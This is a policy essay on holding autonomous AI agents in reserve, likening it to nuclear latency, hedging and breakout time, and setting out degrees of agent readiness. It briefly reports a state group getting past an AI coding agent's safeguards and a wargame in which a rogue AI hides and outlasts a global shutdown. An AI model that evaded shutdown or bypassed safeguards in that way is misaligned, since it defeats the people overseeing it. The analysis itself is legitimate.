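# Capability latency and hedging as an alternative to deploying autonomous AI

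## The argument for keeping autonomous AI in reserve

In the study of weapons and technology, latency means being able to produce a capability quickly but not having done so. The usual example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and no nuclear weapons. A country may be in that position by accident, because it has the factories and the engineers. If it stays there on purpose, as insurance against a worse future, it is hedging. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, calling it "AI latency".

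A government or company could in principle hedge over autonomous AI in the same way. It would keep in reserve the ability to field such systems quickly, but not build or deploy them until it needed them. This is attractive because some leading researchers think the worst dangers of AI come from autonomous systems, and the US government has already committed itself to using them for defence.

### Tools and agents

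A tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks on request, and does not pursue long-term goals on its own. An autonomous AI, or agent, plans and acts towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. In network security, an engineer can ask a tool to list the flaws in a piece of code, then decide which to fix. An agent with the goal of keeping intruders out might spend days scanning machines, rewriting settings and cutting off suspicious users without approval for each step. The same trained model can be used in both. Much of the difference lies in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

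In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines tools more broadly. He sorts AI systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and counts a system as a tool unless all three are high. By that test, a bot that bids in auctions is a tool even though it acts by itself, because it is narrow and not very intelligent. The argument for a reserve depends on whether a system is autonomous, so it needs the narrower definition.

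### Why defence might need agents

The case for building agents starts from what rivals will do. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which summarises a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes agents that could run an entire hacking campaign of a kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An attacker could run many copies in parallel against a country's banks or energy companies, faster than human defenders could follow. States have strong reasons to want this, and the article predicts that a blanket prohibition would fail. There is already a precedent. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent and used it to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about thirty targets.

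If only AI agents can respond fast enough to attacks by other agents, defenders need them too. The White House drew that conclusion in its March 2026 cyber strategy, pledging to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. The *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* likewise calls for federal agencies to respond "at machine speed".

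*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a player's account of a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went openly rogue. The players shut down AI all over the world and still lost. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers and the players had unplugged everything that might have competed with it. One game is weak evidence, since its outcome rests on the players' own guesses about what such a system could do. But it illustrates how a careful defender could shut down the systems it needs to fight back.

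How soon any of this could happen depends on what agents can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported METR's separate finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

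Aguirre disputes that defence needs the most capable agents. He calls an American race with China for such systems "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first", and would instead spend the money on making society harder to attack, for instance by using AI tools to rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure. If that worked, attackers' agents would find less to exploit. The work would take years, and nobody knows how much would remain exposed.

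*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another defence without agents, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities instead of acting. It could also serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the harmful ones. The guardrail helps with agents whose operators install it, but a hostile state would not submit its agents' plans for checking. A system of this kind might still help human defenders understand what they were facing.

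A cautious defender therefore cannot rule out needing agents one day, but can hold them in reserve instead of fielding them now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken a similar position. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), issued during a dispute with the US department, he refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no person involved, because current models are "simply not reliable enough". But he granted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Two days later, in a television interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he added that "we may need to keep up" with adversaries, and that Anthropic had offered to help prototype the weapons in a sandbox, a closed test environment. By his account, the department was not interested unless it could do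 whatever it wanted from the beginning.

A working prototype that nobody deploys is very nearly a reserve. But Amodei's reasons for holding the weapons back were reliability and oversight, and he did not argue that doing so would itself be a good strategy.

### Six premises

The argument for a reserve concludes that a state or company can hold autonomous AI back without leaving itself defenceless. No published text contains the whole argument. It needs six premises when pieced together from what these authors say, with the gaps filled in.

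1. The ability can be real while the system is unbuilt or undeployed. The best support comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *EU CoP's Security Focus*, a talk in which he called it "very simple" to turn a non-agentic system into an agentic one: put it in a loop that feeds its actions and observations back to it as input, and store its goals. If he is wrong about that, a reserve is only a plan on paper. If he is right, there is an awkward consequence, which Aguirre also notices. A very capable general system may be hard to build in any form that people can't easily turn autonomous, and then the holder has held back rather little.

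2. Holding back removes much of the danger. Bengio and colleagues tie the severe risks of AI closely to autonomous agents, and in his talk Bengio traced every scenario of lost human control to agency. But he also warned that people could turn a very intelligent, honest system into a weapon, or into an agent, and that somebody therefore has to secure it. Suppose most of the danger arrives with the trained model, because thieves can copy it or because it misbehaves during testing. The holder then gives up the benefits of agents and keeps most of the risk.

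3. The holder can activate the reserve in time. Activation covers all the steps that turn a reserve into working systems with permission to act, and writing the software may be the shortest of them. Someone also has to test the agents, find the chips to run them, connect them to the networks they will defend and obtain the authority to let them loose. Should this take longer than the attack, the reserve may be some use in a long conflict and none in a short one.

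4. The reserve deters rivals, or reassures them. These effects pull against each other, since a rival is deterred by a reserve that looks strong and close to hand, and reassured by one that looks likely to stay on the shelf. A reserve that did neither could still defend its owner. The rival would race on regardless, however, and might decide to strike before activation was complete.

5. The reserve keeps its value as technology moves. Aguirre expects limits on computing power to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and thinks any level of AI capability that somebody develops will probably spread, because it is useful and it is software. A reserve built around last year's model could then meet attackers using this year's. To prevent that, the holder would have to keep training stronger models, and would be back in much of the race it had hoped to avoid.

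6. Activation stays under legitimate control. Amodei asked of a large drone fleet "who is holding the button and who can say no". The Just Security article would require executive-level authorisation, with a written risk assessment, for high-risk offensive operations by the most capable cyber agents. Without some such control, a reserve hands a ready instrument to whichever leader, faction or company gets hold of the button, and a false alarm could set it off.

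If the fourth premise were false, the argument would be weaker but would not fail. The argument depends more on the second and third premises, which are in tension. Keeping the systems closer to working order lets the holder activate them faster, but it also means that waiting avoids less of the danger. The hardest question for the proposal is whether any level of readiness satisfies both premises.

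### Stopping an attack and answering one

How much the timing matters depends on what the reserve is for. Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an attack, denial and punishment. Denial means making the attack fail, or persuading the attacker that it will. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to securing a car with cameras and theft-prevention devices, so that a thief looks for an easier target. Punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, and nuclear retaliation is the clearest example. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) explains that if both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike, the near-certainty of a devastating reply should stop either from striking first.

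A simple model in *Deterrence theory* shows where each of them acts. An attacker holds off when

Costs × P(Costs) > Benefits × P(Benefits)

where P(Costs) is the probability that the defender carries out its threat and P(Benefits) the probability that the attack succeeds. Punishment works on the left side of the inequality. Denial works on the right, mostly by lowering the chance of success.

Delay matters much less for reprisal than for defence. A reprisal can still harm the attacker a month later, provided that the means of reprisal survived and the victim still wants to use them, but a defence that late may block nothing. For this reason, The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) insists that denial needs strong forces already in or near the place of attack, unlike a "tripwire", a small force meant to trigger retaliation.

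This is a problem for an AI reserve. A state can already punish an attack by hostile agents in other ways, from sanctions to missiles. It may lack a way to stop the agents while they work, which is denial, the use in which delay does the most harm. If hostile agents need two days to disable a power grid and the reserve takes three weeks to activate, the defender's agents would arrive after the grid had gone down. They would still be useful for clearing out the intruders and perhaps preventing a second attack.

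### A European proposal for "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride come closest to a published plan for a reserve, though the emergency they consider is Europe losing access to foreign AI. Europe depends on advanced AI from abroad, mainly from the United States, and they think it cannot afford to compete at the frontier. They cite an estimate that a European digital stack would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. Only adopting foreign systems would be cheaper, but it would leave Europe without a fallback. They therefore want Europe to keep using the best foreign AI while maintaining the capacity to build a "good enough" replacement in a crisis. They compare this to surge capacity, which is production capability that a country keeps idle or lightly used so that it can raise output quickly in an emergency.

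Willing countries would form a coalition first, without waiting for the whole continent to agree. Each member would need some national strength in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify; in France that might be Mistral. The plan has five elements. A flagship programme, based in a permanent lab, would develop the skills to distil leading open-weight models (train smaller models to imitate them) and keep adapting them, as Singapore does in its SEA-LION programme. Members would invest in shared computing power and good datasets at home. They would develop a workforce that knows the whole process, from preparing data to deployment and safety, so that they do not rely only on foreign suppliers for this knowledge. Their governments would commit to buying some open-source AI. They would also practise switching between providers until it became routine.

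The fifth element is agreement on when to activate this capacity. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest as triggers sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, or an interruption of access that hits critical sectors. They expect that without agreed thresholds Europe would be paralysed when it most needs to act, so they call for an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the treaty clause under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They also stress that none of this capacity would sit idle, because the engineers who adapt models would do useful work in peacetime.

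This supports some of the six premises. It makes a plausible case that a country can keep the ability to produce an AI system without keeping the system itself, and a permanent lab that keeps adapting new models is a sensible answer to obsolescence. The demand for agreed triggers begins to address the problem of control, but leaves open who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. On deterrence, it offers only the assertion that AI latency "delivers long-term resilience and deterrence", without explaining whom it would deter or how.

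The proposal does not address the danger of autonomous systems, because it does not aim to avoid them. Under this plan, Europe could run agents every day, using foreign ones in normal times and its own after a cut-off. The emergency it covers is also less severe than an attack by hostile frontier agents. If an American supplier withdrew its models, a replacement that arrived two months late would still restore most of what Europe had lost, and a model somewhat behind the frontier would be good enough for most public services. A defender facing hostile frontier agents could not rely on a late or weaker model. An export ban is also public, whereas autonomous intruders will probably be significantly harder to detect than today's hacking tools, according to the Just Security article.

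The nuclear comparison also needs some care. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, notes that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon system. Making a warhead still takes some work for a government that has reactors and separated plutonium, whereas turning the models and chips it uses for office work into an autonomous agent may take much less.

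## Nuclear latency, hedging and breakout time

Specialists have argued since the 1970s about how quickly a country with reactors and separated plutonium could build a bomb. Their estimates range from days to years, partly because some count only the time needed to produce the explosive material, while others count all the time needed to build a working weapon. Applying their terms to AI would carry over this confusion unless the terms are defined exactly.

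### A capability and an intention

In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat describes latency as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills that nuclear weapons require, "without full operational weaponization". Latency in this sense doesn't depend on a country's intentions, but hedging does, so two countries could own identical plants while only one of them was hedging.

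*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) uses "latency" more narrowly, for capabilities that a country accumulates unintentionally as a by-product of other programmes. On its rough scale, a latent state is more than two years from a weapon and a hedging state more than six months. A threshold state could acquire at least one nuclear device within three to six months of deciding to. India and Pakistan were past the threshold in the 1990s because they had the components and could assemble them within hours or days. Pilat's broader meaning is more useful for AI because it lets an observer ask whether a company or state has a capability before asking why it does.

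A hedge can last a long time. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had held back without giving up the option, and he gave most of the credit to a political climate that the United States had created. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, by Levite and Dalton's account, did not start manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves room for hedging because it forbids its non-nuclear members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but never defines manufacture, and it lets members withdraw at ninety days' notice.

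States have held a dangerous capability in reserve for decades, but doing so is expensive. Fissile material lasts, whereas facilities, knowledge and staff deteriorate unless the state pays to maintain them. Most governments that began working towards the nuclear threshold eventually abandoned the effort.

Outsiders also struggle to tell a hedge from an ordinary civil programme. Carlson's *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, a paper from just after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, lists signs of hedging. The technical signs include computer models of nuclear explosions, detonation systems suited to a bomb, reactors that readily yield weapons-grade plutonium, and ballistic missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. Other signs are political, such as a military confrontation with a neighbour. Heavy military involvement in a supposedly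 civil programme and purchases on the black market are also signs.

Many of these signs have an innocent explanation on their own, and Carlson gives more weight to combinations. He concedes that the only visible sign of a hedge may be a fissile material programme with no clear civil justification. An AI reserve would rarely have even an equivalent of that sign, because data centres and capable models nearly always have a commercial use.

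### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) divides bomb-making into three steps. A state has to obtain fissile material, turn it into an explosive device, and fit the device to a missile or other means of delivery. The first is by far the hardest.

Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and less than one percent of it is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Latency arises because both kinds of plant also have civil uses. Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries since the 1940s, from laboratory rigs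 to commercial plants. Far fewer countries have the capability at any one time. Outside the nuclear-armed states, Carlson counted ten countries in 2015 that had demonstrated enrichment or reprocessing, and only Germany and Japan had demonstrated both.

The number of failed attempts shows how difficult it is to produce nuclear material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces figures from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, on every country known to have pursued centrifuges or reprocessing. Seven of the eighteen countries that pursued centrifuges produced material, after an average of fourteen years. Thirteen of the nineteen that pursued reprocessing did so, after an average of ten years.

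Sagan also shows how badly analysts go wrong when they ignore this step. One well-known dataset scored countries on measures such as nitric acid production, electricity supply and the manufacture of cars and radios, a proxy for expertise in electronics and explosives. It rated Trinidad and Tobago as closer to the bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. Another dataset, built on the assumption that anyone could buy uranium on the open market, listed 48 latent states in 1992. A count of AI engineers and data centres could mislead in the same way if the real obstacle to fielding agents were something else, such as testing them or getting permission to use them.

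### Japan

Japan has both technologies and has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s. As a non-nuclear member of the treaty, it accepts safeguards, the declarations and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors can account for the plutonium, but they have no routine mandate to look for warhead design or missile work, and no power to stop a government that decides to build weapons. Carlson warns that a well-prepared state with separated plutonium could turn it into weapons before other countries could intervene.

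Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon have varied. Journalists often describe the country as a "screwdriver's turn" from the bomb. Fuhrmann thinks that is a bit of an exaggeration, and Carlson calls it simplistic because it leaves out the warhead, the delivery system and Japan's strong commitment against nuclear weapons. According to Sagan, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues listed Japan in 1977 among nine countries that could make a first weapon within a year. They assumed that Japan would convert the material to metal, design the weapon, build it and prepare a test at the same time. Levite and Dalton now say Japan could build a weapon "within a matter of months".

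It is less clear whether Japan is hedging. A secret government study at the end of the 1960s concluded that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons, because American protection was enough and a bomb would isolate the country. Yet Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers who valued Japan's latent capability, one of whom called it a "tacit nuclear deterrent".

In 2025 Japan's prime minister announced that her government would reassess the three non-nuclear principles, under which the country does not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. The announcement met opposition at home. That December an unnamed official in her office suggested that Japan should consider acquiring nuclear weapons. China protested, and the government replied that its policy had not changed. In July 2026 Levite and Dalton reported that the review was still going on and that there was little public evidence of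 active plans for a weapons option. The official's remark made China more suspicious of Japan's nuclear plants, although it changed nothing about the plants themselves.

Japan's example gives only limited support for holding a capability in reserve, because an ally with thousands of warheads protects Japan during the months it would need to build a weapon. A state that held back its AI agents would need similar protection while it deployed them, either from an ally's agents or from defences that worked without agents.

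### The arithmetic of breakout

Breakout time is the time between deciding to build a withheld capability and being able to use it. Nuclear analysts usually measure only part of it, the time needed to make enough fissile material for one bomb. Levite and Dalton give the IAEA's figure for a first weapon as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

For uranium the calculation is a division:

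Breakout time = separative work for one bomb ÷ separative work the plant does in a year

Separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU), is the effort needed to separate uranium's lighter isotope from its heavier one. A plant's yearly output is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the yearly output of each, so a treaty can lengthen breakout time by limiting how many centrifuges a country runs or how much each can produce.

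According to Carlson, Iran would have needed twelve months under the 2015 deal to produce the uranium for one weapon. Iranian spokesmen had talked of eventually building a plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year, 200 times the 5,000 SWU that the deal allowed. That plant could produce the same uranium in 1/200 of a year, or 1.8 days, close to Carlson's figure of "as little as two days".

The standard formula for separative work gives nearly the same requirement:

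S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The masses have to balance, so F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w) and W = F − P. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with waste at 0.3 percent, takes about 4,800 SWU.

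The same formula shows what a stock of enriched uranium does to the answer. Only the feed changes from one row to the next:

| Uranium-235 in the starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work left to do | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | about 12 months |
| 4 percent (typical reactor fuel) | 610 kg | 1,630 SWU | 4 months |
| 20 percent | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 5 weeks |
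| 60 percent | 38 kg | 110 SWU | 8 days |

Most of the effort goes into the early stages. By the time uranium reaches 4 percent, the plant has discarded nearly nine-tenths of the original mass and done two-thirds of the work, although the material is still only reactor fuel. At 60 percent, the level to which Iran was enriching until the attacks of 2025, about 98 percent of the work is done. This is why the deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. The times are idealised, since they exclude delays from rearranging the centrifuges and from breakdowns. But a government with uranium to spare could finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste.

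If Bengio is right that it is easy to turn a model into an agent, a developer with a trained model has already done most of the work, like a state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

None of this includes the time needed to make a weapon out of the uranium. Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work of building a first uranium bomb into 196 tasks and estimated in 2006 that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, about four years. Sagan thinks their method could overestimate the time, because it assumes American standards of testing and reliability that a desperate government might skip, or underestimate it, because it assumes American competence that such a government might lack. He concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera".

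People inside a programme can also be wrong about its progress. Levite and Dalton recall that Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible, and that experts who have never put all the pieces together tend to underestimate how hard it is. The owner of an AI reserve would similarly be relying on its engineers' promises, unless it made them rehearse.

### What it means to have the bomb

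In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, an essay critical of plans for complete nuclear disarmament, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalled asking in 1976 whether India had the bomb. He had argued that people cared little whether India had a finished weapon in storage. When they said it had the bomb, they meant that it had the people, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it decided to. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army: "not really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today."

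Schelling considers a useful description of a country's nuclear capability to be a schedule showing how many weapons its government could mobilise, of what yield, and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India has already produced weapons and might need a few weeks or less to produce them again, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

An AI reserve needs the same kind of schedule. A government might have one agent working in a laboratory on day 3 and ten thousand guarding the electricity grid on day 90, and an official could truthfully say on either date that the country "had" autonomous defence. A single breakout time would not distinguish between these two situations. The schedule would have to show how many agents would be running on each date, how capable they would be, and which networks they would be allowed to act on.

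### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes several proposals to control chips as governments control uranium, because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But enriching uranium to 60 percent has little civil purpose, whereas companies buy huge numbers of chips for ordinary business. A large AI power that gave up agents would therefore keep most of the chips it needed to run them. This would make its reserve easier to maintain, but it would also make it harder for others to believe that it had given up much.

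The analogy between nuclear and AI latency is weakest on copying. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, and its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for, so an AI reserve should be much quicker to expand than a nuclear one. Someone who stole a finished model would need only the computers to run it. Soviet spies got important secrets out of the wartime American bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants before it could use them. According to the review, the release of a model's trained parameters has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

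Nuclear programmes can be hard to detect. Carlson notes that centrifuge plants are relatively easy to conceal, and Schelling reckoned that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in his freezer. Chips are even harder to detect because they are not radioactive. One study in the review nevertheless argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear ones if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance. That might work for a limit on total computing power, but it would work less well for a promise not to deploy agents, because the same chips can switch quickly from running a tool to running an agent. An inspector would therefore learn much less about a country's breakout time from counting its chips than from weighing its enriched uranium.

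A nuclear explosion is the most obvious proof that a weapon design works, but preparations for one can reveal the programme. A state can build weapons without such a test. South Africa built six in the 1980s, after the United States and the Soviet Union had discovered its test site in 1977 and pressed the government to stop. Engineers can also carry out a "cold" test, which leaves out the fissile material and so produces no nuclear yield. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a trial in a closed network, but this cannot leave out the dangerous element, because testing an agent's autonomy requires letting it act autonomously. Unlike a proven bomb design, an agent would also need retesting whenever the model or the networks changed.

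The last difference is that progress in AI can speed up further progress. AI models write code and assist with research, including research on the next models, whereas a stock of plutonium does not help anyone invent a better centrifuge. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is consistent with this, though other things could also have caused it. A hedger therefore loses more by waiting with AI than with plutonium. Japan's plutonium would be as destructive in ten years as it is today, however many warheads its neighbours built, but a shelved AI model would fall behind newer ones. If rivals were using their own models to do the research, the gap could widen faster the longer the owner waited.

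## Degrees of readiness between a tool and a fielded autonomous system

A government that has chosen not to deploy autonomous AI may have only the chips and engineers it would need to build an agent, or it may have a finished agent installed on the electricity grid's computers with the autonomous mode switched off. Building an agent might take many months, whereas an operator could switch on the finished one's autonomous mode in seconds.

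Nuclear strategists have used the word "virtual" just as loosely. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) reviewed decades of proposals for virtual nuclear weapons, which a state could build or reassemble but would not keep ready. In 1984 the disarmament activist Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing the weapons while letting countries stay in "a particular, defined state of readiness" to make them again. A 1993 RAND study outlined a scenario in which major powers could rebuild hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal would have removed warheads from their missiles, leaving states able to restore a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

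### Six degrees

The scale below distinguishes six conditions in which a state or company might keep an autonomous system. It is meant for comparing cases, and no government or standards body uses it. Each condition is illustrated with an agent built to defend an electricity grid.

1. Ingredients. The holder has people, data and chips, but no model good enough for the job.
2. Tool model. The holder has a capable model that answers questions about the grid's security. Nobody has trained it to act as an agent.
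3. Shelved scaffold. Engineers have also written a scaffold that lets the tool model act on a network, tested it and put it away.
4. Stored agent. The developer has trained a model to act over many steps, saved its weights (the numbers that training produces) and not run it since.
5. Internal agent. The developer runs the agent, but only for its own staff and on its own computers.
6. Switched-off mode. The grid operator has installed the agent and uses it as an adviser. Changing a setting would let it act alone.

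| Degree | Work left before use | Who could observe it | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | All of it, starting with training a model | Outsiders can see data centres and hiring, but not their purpose | Enrichment or reprocessing plants |
| Tool model | A scaffold or agent training, then testing, connection to the grid and permission | Anyone who can use the model, or only staff if it is private | Separated plutonium |
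| Shelved scaffold | Retesting on the current model and network, connection, permission | Staff and spies | Weapon components in storage |
| Stored agent | Testing outside its training environment, connection, permission | Staff and spies | Warheads kept apart from missiles |
| Internal agent | Adapting it to the grid, finding more chips, permission | Staff, and any outside testers the developer admits | Nuclear explosions for civil engineering |
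| Switched-off mode | An operator's decision | Rivals may know that the system exists, but not how the operator has set it | Missiles that carry warheads but are off alert |

The rows run only roughly from least to most ready. Training an agent involves letting it act, usually in simulated environments, so a stored agent that has "never run" must have run during training, but not since. Its holder would know how it performed in training but very little about how it would behave on a real grid. A holder with a tool model and a well-tested scaffold might be ready sooner.

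The nuclear counterparts also fit some degrees of readiness better than others. The unassembled weapons that India and Pakistan had in the 1990s are a fairly close match for a shelved scaffold. An internal agent has no good match, because it may write software all day, while an unused warhead does no useful work. The closest is the "peaceful" nuclear explosion, which the Soviet Union used for excavation and India claimed to have carried out in 1974.

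In 1990, two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, suggested measuring readiness by the time left until a weapon could be deployed. In what they called a "virtual deployment", according to Ford, a state would bring a weapon to within a set time of being deployable and hold it there. A planner would find that time more useful than a list of steps. But for an AI agent, it would change whenever the model or the network did, and an outsider could not check it.

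### Public models and internal ones

A public chat model seems to be a tool model, but anyone can download a scaffold for it. If Bengio is right that a loop and some stored goals are enough to turn such a model into an agent, a user could do this at home. Readiness would then depend on who holds the model as well as on the model itself, because the company selling the chat service and the user running the loop would be at different degrees of readiness with the same model.

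If the company runs the model on its own computers, it keeps some control because it can refuse requests or close the account. That control is imperfect, and hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. If the company has published the weights, it has no such control. Many public models are also already more than tools. Anthropic sells a coding agent that uses the same Claude models as its chat window, so those models have already had the training that a true tool model lacks. A country that counts a public model as part of its reserve should assume that its rivals have the same reserve.

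The opposite case is a frontier model that only its developer's staff can use. Such a model can be deployed without being released, depending on what the staff do with it. It is a tool if they ask it questions, but it is working as an agent if it rewrites the company's code and runs experiments overnight, with permission to act on systems the company relies on. The company then gets the benefits of autonomy, perhaps including faster research, along with the hazards, even though the model has no outside customers.

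Whether an agent counts as deployed depends more on what it can affect than on who employs its users. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to develop a weapons prototype in a sandbox. That prototype would have been closer to a stored agent, since it could not have affected anything outside the test. A release to selected outside organisations, like the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is deployment if those organisations let the model act on their systems.

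### Weapons with an automatic mode

Navies have had switchable autonomy for decades. An American naval training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines readings from a ship's sensors and matches weapons to threats. Crews can use it as a decision aid that recommends when to engage. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons, transmits jamming signals or launches decoys without waiting for the crew.

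Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles automatically. Most of the US Navy's surface warships carry it, according to Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting*. Aegis is a larger system that controls a warship's radar and missiles. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated and designed to work "from detection to kill". A mode called Auto Special lets Aegis engage every threat it detects without human authorisation, according to *AEGIS Combat System (AI)* on the anonymous website Artificial Weapons, which is a weaker source than the Navy's own texts.

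These guns are a last resort. National Security Journal reports that, during fighting off the coast of Yemen, the crew of the USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile that had got through the ship's other defences and come within one nautical mile. It also reports that a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a friendly American aircraft in 1996.

A Phalanx gun with its automatic mode switched off would be an odd example of a latent capability. The navy has already built, tested and installed the gun and trained people to use it, so only the decision to switch the mode on is missing. US policy also classifies such weapons by what they can do, whatever their current setting. The Pentagon's directive, as worded in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further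 intervention". The UN talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, exclude existing systems, so participants regard any ban as pre-emptive, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes.

A navy can also acquire latency as a by-product. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Embrace the Fuzzy Line Between Automation and Optional Manning* (2020) noted that developers were integrating the software for uncrewed vessels with the code library behind Aegis. The same programs could assist a crew or let a large ship operate without one. Until somebody tested such a ship without its crew, it would be slightly less ready than a shelved scaffold.

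The comparison with ships' guns has limits. A Phalanx reacts to things flying towards the ship and does not plan a campaign, so it barely meets the definition of an agent used for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* argues that autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety are different problems. Software on a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded, and it isn't yet clear what a large language model would add. Ships' guns are good evidence that a switch can keep an autonomous mode in reserve for years, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be safe to leave a general-purpose agent one setting away from acting alone.

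### Governments that keep the option open

On 13 April 2018 China told the UN talks in Geneva that it wanted a new protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added it to a list of 26 states in favour of a ban. But when the campaign asked for details, the delegation said it supported banning the use of such weapons, not their development or production (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms (Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

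China's definition left even more room. In an April 2018 paper, China defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania observed that a weapon with a shutdown failsafe would fall outside the definition. In a 2022 working paper, China used the same traits to identify "unacceptable" weapons and asked states to balance humanitarian concerns with "legitimate defense development".

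A ban on use alone would let a state build and store autonomous weapons. China's definition would also let the state field them, provided it could stop them. This position is good evidence that China wanted to keep the option, but it doesn't show how far China had pursued it.

American officials have been more explicit about the condition. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not "delegate lethal authority to a machine", although NZ Herald also quoted him making an exception for events too fast for human reactions. A year later, Breaking Defense (2017) reported, he told an audience that the Pentagon did not want "at this time" to pursue weapons that chose their own targets. Scharre's *The Terminator Dilemma* quotes his worry about how the country would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines made faster decisions. The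 official position was much the same in March 2026, when US policy did not prohibit autonomous weapons and officials had said that rivals might compel the country to develop them.

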